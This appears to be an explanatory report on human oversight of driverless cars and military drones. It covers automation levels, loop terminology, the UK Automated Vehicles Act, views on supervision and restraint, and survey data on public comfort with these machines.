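# Public perception of unexpected behaviour in driverless cars and military drones

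## What driverless cars and military drones are, and who watches them

A driverless car drives itself within a set area or under set conditions and needs no person ready to take over. A military drone is an uncrewed aircraft or boat that armed forces use to observe or attack. It usually has a pilot, who sits somewhere else. In both, software does part of a driver's or pilot's work, and the people responsible for the machine generally keep someone on hand to catch its mistakes, whether in the driver's seat, in an operations centre or at the other end of a radio link.

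Unexpected behaviour is any action by a machine that the people operating it, watching it or sharing space with it did not foresee, whether or not the machine followed its design. Examples include a car that brakes for no visible reason and a car that startles the driver behind by doing exactly what its engineers intended. How much a watcher can do about such behaviour depends on how much of the task the machine leaves to a person, which varies more than the phrase "self-driving" suggests.

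### The levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The official names (partial, conditional, high automation) mean little to an outsider. The levels are easier to understand in terms of who must watch the road and what happens if that person does not.

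| Level | What the car does | Who must watch the road | If nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | The driver | Nobody is driving |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The driver | Half of the driving goes undone |
| 2 (supervised automation) | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The driver, at all times | The car carries on, and nobody catches its errors |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives in set conditions | Nobody, but a person must take over on request | The car drives on for some seconds after its request; a safe stop is not certain |
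| 4 (driverless car) | Drives within a set area or set conditions | Nobody | The car must reach a safe state by itself |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nobody | As at Level 4 |

Level 2 is the easiest level to misunderstand. The car keeps its lane, holds its distance and slows for traffic, so to a passenger it seems to drive itself. But the person behind the wheel is still the driver and "must constantly supervise" the system, according to the chart SAE International (2021) issued to accompany the standard. *Levels of Automation*, published by the American carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, uses stronger wording, saying the driver has to be ready to take control with or without warning. There may be no warning because the system won't sound an alarm about an obstacle it has failed to detect.

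SAE International assigns levels of driving automation by the role designers expect a person to play, not by what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. A car's level therefore does not show whether anyone is watching, and people tend to watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails.

At Level 3 the person may look away from the road, but must take control when the system requests it, which is called a takeover. Under an earlier edition of the standard, from SAE International (2016), the car keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. Someone who has been reading has that long to look up, work out what is going on and act. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* warns that a mechanical failure may force the driver to take over without any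 request, so the driver must still pay attention to the car.

Level 4 removes that duty. If something goes wrong, the car itself has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, typically a stop. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page sheet from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the person's role as "you ride". Companies do keep remote staff. In remote assistance, they respond to a car's requests for information or suggest a path while the car goes on driving. Remote driving is a different job, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance.

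An automation level describes the driving feature in use, not the vehicle. The same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later, when the owner has turned the system off or wrongly believes it is on.

### Drones and the loop

No six-step scale exists for weapons, but the same question sorts them fairly well. A remotely piloted drone moves and fires on the commands of a distant person. Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine work this way. Soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones because the pilot steers using the picture from the drone's own camera. If the pilot stops watching or the link breaks, nobody is flying the drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) recounts how Russian jamming broke the link often enough to push Ukraine towards drones that can finish an attack without it.

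The result is automated terminal guidance. According to Kyiv Independent, the pilot picks an object on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher, while the video link still holds. Image-recognition software then keeps the drone pointed at that object after the link has gone. It can do this without identifying the object, because it only has to find the same thing again in the next frame, much as a camera keeps a face in focus.

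An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It differs from a weapon with terminal guidance in that it chooses the target itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A drone that homes in on the tank its pilot clicked is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it went out to find and hit any tank of that model. Such weapons are not new. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* points out that Israel's Harpy, in service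 since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch.

Most public discussion uses a looser vocabulary. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each action, on the loop if a person can stop an action, and out of the loop if no person can intervene in time. These terms map roughly onto the American classes. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons have one on the loop, and other autonomous weapons have none. However, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the Defense Department's policy, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials and world leaders still cite a requirement that does not exist. The department does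 require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open how much is appropriate. Even the term "autonomous weapons" is still disputed, according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The loop terms are also limited because they describe a person's role at one moment, and that role can change during an attack. A pilot who selects a vehicle as the target is in the loop. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot is out of the loop for the rest of the flight and cannot call the drone back if a bus pulls in front of the target. The terms also apply to cars, with similar limits. A driver at Level 2 is on the loop, able to overrule the car but never asked to approve a turn. That role helps only if the driver is watching and has time to act.

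### Where unexpected behaviour comes from

Machines of both kinds surprise people for four reasons, which call for different remedies.

The machine may misperceive something, as when a car's software mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a solid object and the car brakes hard. It may perceive a situation well enough but have no rule for it, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. It may work as designed but surprise its users, as when a driver touches the brake and the cruise control switches off, as the manual describes, but the driver still expects the car to hold its speed. Or many machines may fail at once, as when a mobile network goes down and every taxi that relies on it stops in the same minute.

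Mechanical failure is different from unexpected behaviour. A burst tyre or a seized motor could also happen in a car with no software. A rough test is whether a mechanic could fix the fault by fitting an identical new part. An identical new camera would not fix a car that responds wrongly to police officers. The test has borderline cases, such as a cracked lens, which is a broken part that causes a misperception, but it excludes most purely mechanical faults from debates about automation.

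The U.S. Department of Defense groups many kinds of problem under "failure", which it defines as any loss of intended function. The causes it lists include malfunctions, coding errors, faulty interaction between person and machine, unanticipated situations on the battlefield, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Drones differ from driverless cars in that enemies constantly try to make them misperceive their surroundings, while few people try to do this to a driverless taxi. The department uses a separate term, "unintended engagement", for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This term applies whatever the cause, even if the weapon worked perfectly and someone misunderstood it.

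How much a human watcher can help depends on the kind of unexpected behaviour. A person looking at the road can identify the bag correctly. The driver who misunderstood the cruise control was already watching the road, but needed to understand the system better. When a whole fleet stops, a person in each car could cope, but a small remote team may face hundreds of problems at once.

### Deployment at the end of 2026

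Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the most visible driverless service in the United States. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the service operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024. The number of cities changes quickly and varies slightly by source. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gave 14 in early September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. According to company figures reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June and were adding about 50 million a quarter.

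Waymo's service is unevenly spread across its cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio or Denver. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or roughly 357,000 a week according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), so California probably still accounts for most of the business. The whole fleet had about 4,000 cars in October. Waymo was aiming for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, which relays reporting by Semafor.

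Other firms are smaller, but Zoox, Motional and Tesla are all expanding in American cities. On 3 September Tesla began offering rides in Austin in its Cybercab, a two-seater whose passengers cannot take over because it has no steering wheel or brake pedal. Federal regulators opened an inquiry the next day into whether the car complies with safety rules, as the Associated Press reported in NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). In London, robotaxis from Waymo and from Uber with its British partner Wayve began to appear after the transport authority granted licences in August, according to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. Baidu and other Chinese firms have built their own services in Chinese cities.

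Private buyers cannot get any of this. NHTSA tells American consumers that every vehicle on sale requires the driver's full attention at all times, so the most advanced automation on the ordinary market is supervised. Examples are Ford's BlueCruise and, despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Kittelson's *Level 3 Automation Is Here* gives Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as its example of conditional automation (Level 3), but NHTSA says this technology is not widely available in consumer cars. Most people who own an automated car therefore have to supervise it, while passengers in driverless cars do not.

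In late 2026, a human usually picks an armed drone's target, and software may finish the attack. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres, or 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. But the maker of the Lupynis told NPR that its technology can also choose a target autonomously. Russia fields AI-enabled drones too.

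Some recent reports describe drones that choose their own targets, but they are hard to check. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of a Russian drone that, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), had selected its victims by itself. A Ukrainian developer claims that Ukrainian drones have selected and killed targets in a test with no human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially fields no such systems (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Openly conducted trials are better documented. In Sweden in January, a drone with software from the firm Scaleout found several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it. A pilot stood by as the human on the loop, with a link that worked throughout, but never used it, TechRadar reports.

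The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare in September. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, questioned officials on ten of the projects, including some for identifying targets automatically. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

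## Three views of how much human oversight is realistic

Officials on three Pentagon projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems. That matters only if a monitor could help, and carmakers, crash investigators, regulators and campaigners disagree about whether one could. They hold three broad views. Supporters of supervision want to keep a person in charge and make sure that person stays alert. Supporters of system oversight would free the person from the moment-to-moment task and control the machine through its design, testing, fleet-wide data and the liability of the company behind it. Supporters of restraint would not deploy any machine that nobody can control in time. An organisation can take different views of different machines, for example by welcoming driverless taxis while seeking a ban on autonomous weapons.

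### Keep an alert person in charge

The case for supervision is that people and machines fail in different ways. Software does not get tired, drunk or bored, while a person recognises the drifting plastic bag or police officer's wave that can confuse a car. If their errors are unrelated, each will catch most of the other's. Suppose a car misses one hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. Both would miss the same hazard only once in 100,000.

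Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system on roughly this argument. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), the company tells owners that a collision is less likely when the system is on and "under your active supervision". It also claims that owners do supervise. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for exemptions from European rules, examines 513 million lane changes by Tesla cars in North America. Only 2.5% of them came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver-monitoring system. Tesla takes this as a sign of high attentiveness, but the figure leaves out any lapse that the camera missed.

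The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, accepted much of the argument when it approved the system. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW credits "continuous and strict monitoring" of the driver with making the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. It tested the system for more than 18 months and now requires monthly rather than yearly safety reports. However, RDW compared the system with other assisted cars, which doesn't establish whether any of them is safer than a car driven without assistance.

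American safety bodies want stricter monitoring too, but they are less optimistic about partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, sees no evidence that it makes driving safer. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* gives this as the reason for demanding safeguards, since the technology makes it easier for drivers' attention to wander. For a good rating, a system must track both the driver's gaze and hands, and give visible and audible warnings. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in Streetsblog's *How Automakers Can Stop Humans from Over-Relying on Automated Safety Tech* that the aim is for buyers to understand that they are getting driver assistance, not a replacement for the driver.

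The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them, takes a similar view. After two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise, the NTSB (2026) called for federal performance standards, crash-data recording and monitoring that detects distraction. Ford's system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, says she uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids lane-centring because she knows she will get distracted.

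The calculation above wrongly treats the driver's errors as independent of the car's reliability. Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at Volvo, found on a test track that alerts kept employees' eyes on the road, but almost 30% still let the car hit an object. He told the Financial Times that they had seen the object but trusted the car to cope (republished in The Irish Times as *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*). If drivers fail to act on 30% of the hazards the car misses, the car and driver in the example together fail about once in 3,300 hazards, some thirty times as often as calculated above.

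Ljung Aust and several other specialists would therefore keep the driver steering, with gentle guidance from the automation. This seems the most defensible form of supervision because the machine does the dull work of watching for mistakes, which BlueCruise leaves to the driver. There is also evidence that machines do this work well. Homendy cites an IIHS finding that rear-end crashes fell by half in vehicles with both forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which respond when the driver makes a mistake.

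Oversight also depends on the driver's ability to supervise the car. Tesla has advertised its system with a 93-year-old driver, and Elon Musk has said that it makes travel safer for older people. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts these claims with Tesla's warning that no feature replaces an attentive driver. Brian White, a personal-injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that slow reactions or poor sight may both lead someone to want such a car and make that person a poor backup for it. Lawyers who sue over crashes have an interest in making this argument, but it follows from Tesla's own instructions.

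For weapons, supervision means that a person approves each attack. Software can keep a drone on target through jamming, while a pilot may notice that a soldier is surrendering or that a truck is carrying civilians. This argument for supervision is stronger for a pilot who is flying the drone than for the driver of a Level 2 car, because searching and steering keep the pilot busy. It weakens as software takes over the search and the pilot only approves its suggestions.

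### Oversee the system instead of each moment

Google's reasons for giving up its plan to sell a supervised car remain the best-known argument for system oversight. In autumn 2012 the company lent Lexus cars with self-driving software to employees from outside the project, for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers drove to the motorway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was filming them.

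Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the project's own account of its trials, reports that drivers enjoyed the self-driving cars. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But drivers also stopped watching the road, and one man turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. The engineers considered ways to keep drivers engaged. To show how hard that is, the account cites a study that NHTSA published in August 2015, after the trials, in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile. Even a driver who took the wheel quickly might not understand what was happening on the road.

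John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, gave a starker account five years after the trials began. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017), a Reuters report, describes videos of employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. Krafcik called this "pretty scary" and said the company had dropped the supervised system within a couple of days of the napping incident. Reuters dates the filmed tests to 2013, which fits trials that began the previous autumn.

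The trials have obvious gaps as evidence. Neither account gives the number of volunteers or how often they looked away, and the story suits a company that now sells driverless rides. Google also acknowledged another motive for removing the driver, which was to carry people who cannot drive. Still, the volunteers were employees who had made a written promise and knew they were being filmed, and ordinary owners have less reason to pay attention.

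If the occupant will not watch the car, someone else has to be responsible for it, and supporters of system oversight see advantages in giving that responsibility to a company. A company that finds an error in its fleet data can correct it in every car it runs, whereas a driver who catches it protects only one. A regulator can also withdraw a whole model from the road, which is easier than retraining its owners.

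Britain has written this approach into law. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to cars that can travel "autonomously", meaning that equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a driver to watch it therefore does not qualify, however well it drives. Its driver stays responsible throughout, and the Act makes it a crime for a business to market such a car in a way that could confuse people into thinking they need not pay attention.

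Every car the government authorises must have an "authorised self-driving entity", the company responsible for the way it drives. In a car that drives itself for only part of a journey, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when the system is on. If the car then runs a red light, that person commits no offence. The company may face a fine, an order to put things right or the loss of its authorisation. The driver's criminal liability does not pass to the company, but Parliament created separate crimes for companies that give false safety information or withhold it.

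The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) lists insurance, seat belts for children and paying tolls among the duties the user-in-charge keeps. The person must also stay awake and in the driving seat, and may not use a mobile phone. The British occupant may therefore stop watching the road, but may not go on to do what Google's volunteers did.

The hardest case is a takeover, in which the car may issue a "transition demand" that gives the user-in-charge a set period to take control. Ministers must try to ensure, as far as is practicable, that the period is long enough, that the car drives safely until it ends and that the car copes safely if nobody responds. The user-in-charge's immunity lapses when the period ends, unless the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with a missed takeover. The law also protects someone who takes the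 wheel moments before a crash if the car created the situation that led to it, unless that person's own careless driving contributed.

A car with nobody in charge on board must also have a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Using such a car without this oversight is a crime, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment if somebody dies.

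Most of this is not yet in operation. The part of the Act on passenger permits came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS says it expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. No occupant can claim the immunity until ministers authorise a car, which they cannot do until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles.

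The draft of that statement, in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that driverless cars match "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought it too low. Ministers replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, that imposing one would delay the safety benefits, and that expecting zero collisions would be unrealistic.

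They also propose judging cars by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. This assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. The assumption needs checking against fleet data, because software could pass a driving test without a fault and still fail at something no examiner had thought of.

System oversight of weapons has a long history. Nobody steers an artillery shell after firing it, so the commander exercises control by choosing the weapon, the place and the time, and by knowing from tests what the weapon will do. Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that the same kind of control suits a drone whose radio link an enemy will jam. But two differences weaken the comparison with cars. Waymo collects data on the same streets every day, whereas an enemy deliberately changes the conditions a drone faces. A regulator can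 also suspend a taxi fleet after an error, while an army at war has strong reasons to keep using its weapons.

### Do not deploy what nobody can control in time

Supporters of restraint accept much of the criticism of human supervision, but they do not think that tests and liability make up for its weaknesses, because they do not regard compensation after a death or a software update as control.

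The best-known holders of this view on weapons are Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Both want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots demands meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand what a machine does, be able to influence it and be answerable for it. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow others with limits on their targets, area and time of operation, as long as a person can intervene.

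They argue that someone who launches an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target and an area, but does not know exactly what it will hit or when, because it strikes when sensor data match a stored profile. The laws of war require attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Those judgments depend on circumstances that may change after launch. If the weapon then kills the wrong people, the commander can say that nobody foresaw it, and the machine cannot be put on trial. One mistake in shared software may also recur in hundreds of weapons before anyone understands it.

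Many campaigners also object on moral grounds that a machine should never decide to kill a person, because doing so reduces that person to a pattern in data. Making the machines more accurate would not answer this objection. The debate about cars has no real counterpart to it, because nobody designs cars to kill.

For cars, restraint usually means requiring proof of safety before a service expands. Its supporters object to rules like those in Texas, where a company needs authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department but can certify for itself that its cars obey traffic law and can reach a safe state after a failure. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* describes a survey by the advocacy group SAVE-US in which majorities in Austin, Dallas and Houston favoured revoking Tesla's robotaxi authorisation until the company shows that the service is safe. Unlike a passenger, a cyclist beside a robotaxi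 has not chosen to use it, which is a good reason to want more than the company's word.

Some groups apply the same caution to cars that a driver supervises. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council told the Dutch authority, RDW, that it had serious concerns about systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and that start manoeuvres themselves.

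If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, however, a long delay will mean more deaths. Human drivers already kill many people, and Homendy gives an early estimate of 39,345 road deaths in the United States in 2024. It is also hard to prove that a car is safe on public roads without testing it there. A small, closely reported trial is the obvious compromise, but it produces evidence on rare, fatal crashes very slowly. With weapons, the difficulty is instead that an army that gives them up has no assurance that its enemy will do the same.

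### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it turns on four questions of fact.

For supporters of supervision, the most important question is whether people can sustain attention. Better cameras would help if drivers who look at the road are also ready to act, but the crashes Ljung Aust describes suggest that some are not. Drivers may also learn to work around the safeguards, as Homendy says a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found. Missy Cummings, then head of a Duke University laboratory on humans and autonomy, told the Associated Press that anyone who relies on a driver to notice a hazard and act within a few seconds will get crashes (Lowy, 2016, *Are humans ready for self-driving cars?*).

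A second dispute is over whether machines are safer without human supervision. To settle it, a driverless car needs to be compared with the same car under an attentive supervisor and with a careful driver whose car has automatic emergency braking, as well as with the average driver. Tesla claims seven times fewer major collisions for its supervised system, but the safety researcher Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the company's claims are too flawed to support any useful conclusion. Waymo's record without drivers is more encouraging, but the UK government warns that one operator's results may not hold for others.

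System oversight also depends on whether remote staff can deal with what the machine cannot. A stalled taxi can usually wait for their help, but there is no time for it when a child runs into the road. Britain's licensed operators will have to detect and respond to problems, but under the Act a car does not count as travelling autonomously if someone is watching it in order to intervene immediately. Their oversight can therefore work only if the car handles every urgent danger itself and the less urgent problems do not all occur at once.

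An armed drone may attack too quickly for a human to veto the strike. The Ukrainian Lupynis drone flies for about its last 18 seconds under computer control. In the 2015 NHTSA study, some drivers needed almost that long to take back control of a car. A drone operator has a different task and may be watching more closely, but still needs a working link, a picture clear enough to see the mistake and enough time to stop the attack.

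## What people say about driverless cars and armed drones in surveys

Most Americans would not feel comfortable riding in a driverless car, and most want a person to make the final decision before a weapon kills. Supporters of supervision and supporters of restraint can both cite these majorities as support. But pollsters usually ask how people feel about the machines and seldom ask what they expect to go wrong, so worry about lost jobs or a hostile government can be mistaken for fear that a machine will do something nobody intended.

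### Discomfort with driverless cars

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a nationally representative sample of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Most (71%) said "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all". Another 16% said they would be somewhat comfortable, and only 7% said very or extremely comfortable. Comfort was low in every age group, income band and region.

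The polling company YouGov asked a similar question in eight countries in autumn 2026. The table adds together the detailed answers that Auto Express published from YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*.

| Country | Very or fairly comfortable | Fairly or very uncomfortable | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% | 12% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% | 20% |
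| United States | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% | 12% |
| France | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% | 7% |

Americans seem slightly more comfortable with driverless cars in the YouGov survey than in Pew's February survey, where 23% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable. The two organisations used different panels and answer scales, so the gap does not show that opinion has changed. Britons were the least comfortable of the eight countries YouGov polled, but the Auto Express headline said they "lead the world" in hating self-driving cars. The magazine also describes the British figure of 73% as discomfort with allowing the cars on the road, while its table is about riding in one, which some people may refuse to do without objecting to others doing it.

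National rankings also hide how much people in the same country disagree. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers collected in 29 countries in 2024 by the International Social Survey Programme. They found that 57% of respondents were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Respondents in Japan and South Korea were more at ease than most, and those in the Philippines were the most concerned. Yet differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to the three uses of technology in the study, so nationality is a weak guide to whether someone would be comfortable riding in a driverless car.

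Discomfort with driverless cars does not always mean that people think the cars will stay dangerous. In the eight-country study, 62% of Singaporeans expected the technology to surpass human drivers one day. Most of the other countries leaned the same way, though Italy was an exception. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars, but that Londoners also tended to believe the cars would eventually be as safe as those with human drivers.

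Many people say they would feel unsafe around driverless cars even when they aren't riding in them. In YouGov's American poll *Driverless Cars*, 61% said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car. As pedestrians, 62% would feel unsafe in a city that had driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them. In the same poll, 34% expected widespread use to increase the number of people killed or injured in traffic. In another round of the poll, 42% did.

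Most people surveyed prefer a taxi with a human driver. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 British adults, 85% would choose one if price and convenience were the same. The Canadian pollster Liaison Strategies surveyed Toronto in November 2026, while Waymo was mapping the city. If both rides cost 20 dollars and arrived at the same time, 71% would choose the human driver and 15% would choose Waymo, according to HeadTopics' *64% of Torontonians back Waymo testing with human driver*. If Waymo were five dollars cheaper, 27% would choose it. In the same poll, 64% supported tests with a human behind the wheel, but only 36% supported paid driverless rides.

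The Toronto answers resemble the case for supervision, but Americans seem to doubt that drivers supervise closely enough. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports a 2026 US survey in which 63% thought drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving did not pay enough attention to the road. The polls were taken in different countries, so the same people may not hold both opinions.

### How many people have ridden in one

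Few survey respondents had been in a driverless car. Pew found that 5% of American adults had ridden in one. Batur and Pendyala, transport researchers at Arizona State University, put the figure at roughly 7%, based on a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. But Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* reports that in autumn 2026 Cox Automotive, which sells services to the car trade, found that about one person in five had ridden in a robotaxi.

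The later date of Cox's survey explains part of the difference, since Waymo opened in several cities between the surveys. The wording probably doesn't explain the difference, because Cox's "robotaxi" is a narrower term than Pew's "driverless car", which could include a demonstration shuttle or a friend's experimental vehicle. Cox's question should therefore have produced a lower figure.

A rough calculation suggests that Cox's figure of one in five is too high for the country as a whole. The United States has about 270 million adults, so one in five would mean about 54 million riders. If the tenfold rise in Waymo's weekly rides since May 2024 was steady, the company would have provided around 35 million rides in that time, many of them to repeat customers. Some rides carried several people, and other companies ran services too, but these are unlikely to bring the total to 54 million different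 adults.

The sample is therefore the most likely explanation. Pew and the Arizona researchers tried to describe all American adults, whereas Marketplace doesn't report how large Cox's sample was or how Cox chose it. A survey that drew heavily on city dwellers or car shoppers would find more riders.

Some respondents may also have misunderstood what they had ridden in. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), a study with a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that 58% of American consumers correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. The other 42% might well count a trip in a friend's Tesla, supervised by the friend, as a driverless ride. This could inflate Pew's figure too. Again assuming steady growth, Waymo had provided only about 20 million rides by February, which is not many for the 13 or 14 million riders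 that 5% implies. For early 2026, 5 to 7% is a better estimate than one in five, and it may still be too high.

### Whether a ride changes minds

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Robotaxi companies could take this as a sign that opinion will improve as more people try the cars.

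But people choose whether to ride, and those who were already comfortable are likely to go first. If a ride had never changed anyone's mind, about 30% of the most comfortable Americans would have to have taken one, compared with about 3% of the rest, to produce Pew's percentages. That ninefold difference seems large but not absurd for a new service in a limited number of cities, where enthusiasts can easily book a car and nervous people can easily avoid one.

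In both 2018 and 2020, the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey, asked 1,000 American adults about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. In 2020, 42% of those who had never used a ride-hailing app supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had used one before the pandemic. Support was above 60% among both frequent and occasional users. The difference between users and non-users remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and other characteristics. Few Americans could have taken a driverless ride by then, so experience of the cars is very unlikely to explain it. Ride-hailing users may be more willing to let a machine drive them because they already let strangers do so.

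Cox's survey offers some evidence that riding also affects people's views. Among those who said they had ridden in a robotaxi, 83% reported that their view of autonomous vehicles had improved afterwards. Simply comparing riders with non-riders would not show whether anyone's view had changed. But the 83% figure relies on people remembering what they used to think, and it comes from the same sample that produced the doubtful one-in-five figure.

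A ride in a robotaxi does not convince everyone. CBT News' *New J.D. Power study reveals most consumers still uneasy about robotaxis* reports that 51% of riders in JD Power's first study of robotaxi passengers, in 2023, had high trust in the technology during the trip. Willing people probably ride first and then like the cars somewhat better, so this figure does not show how a ride would affect the 43% of Americans who told Pew they would be not at all comfortable. To find out, researchers would have to offer free rides to a random selection of people, including reluctant ones, and question both them and a similar group without rides, before and after.

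### Weapons and the final decision

The Cooperative Election Study allows an unusually direct comparison because the same people rated autonomous vehicles and autonomous weapons on the same scale, from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive). Average support for the vehicles was 2.35 in 2018 and 2.41 in 2020, which was not a statistically significant change. Support for the weapons fell from 2.20 to 2.03 over the same period. The midpoint of the scale is 2.5, so respondents leaned against both, and more so against the weapons.

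The researchers also scored people on their use and knowledge of artificial intelligence (AI). People with high scores were more favourable to autonomous vehicles, but the overall score made no significant difference to views on autonomous weapons. This may be because Americans can try a navigation app or a robot taxi but have no comparable experience of an autonomous weapon. The result gives little support to the idea that the public will come to accept such weapons as it gets used to AI elsewhere.

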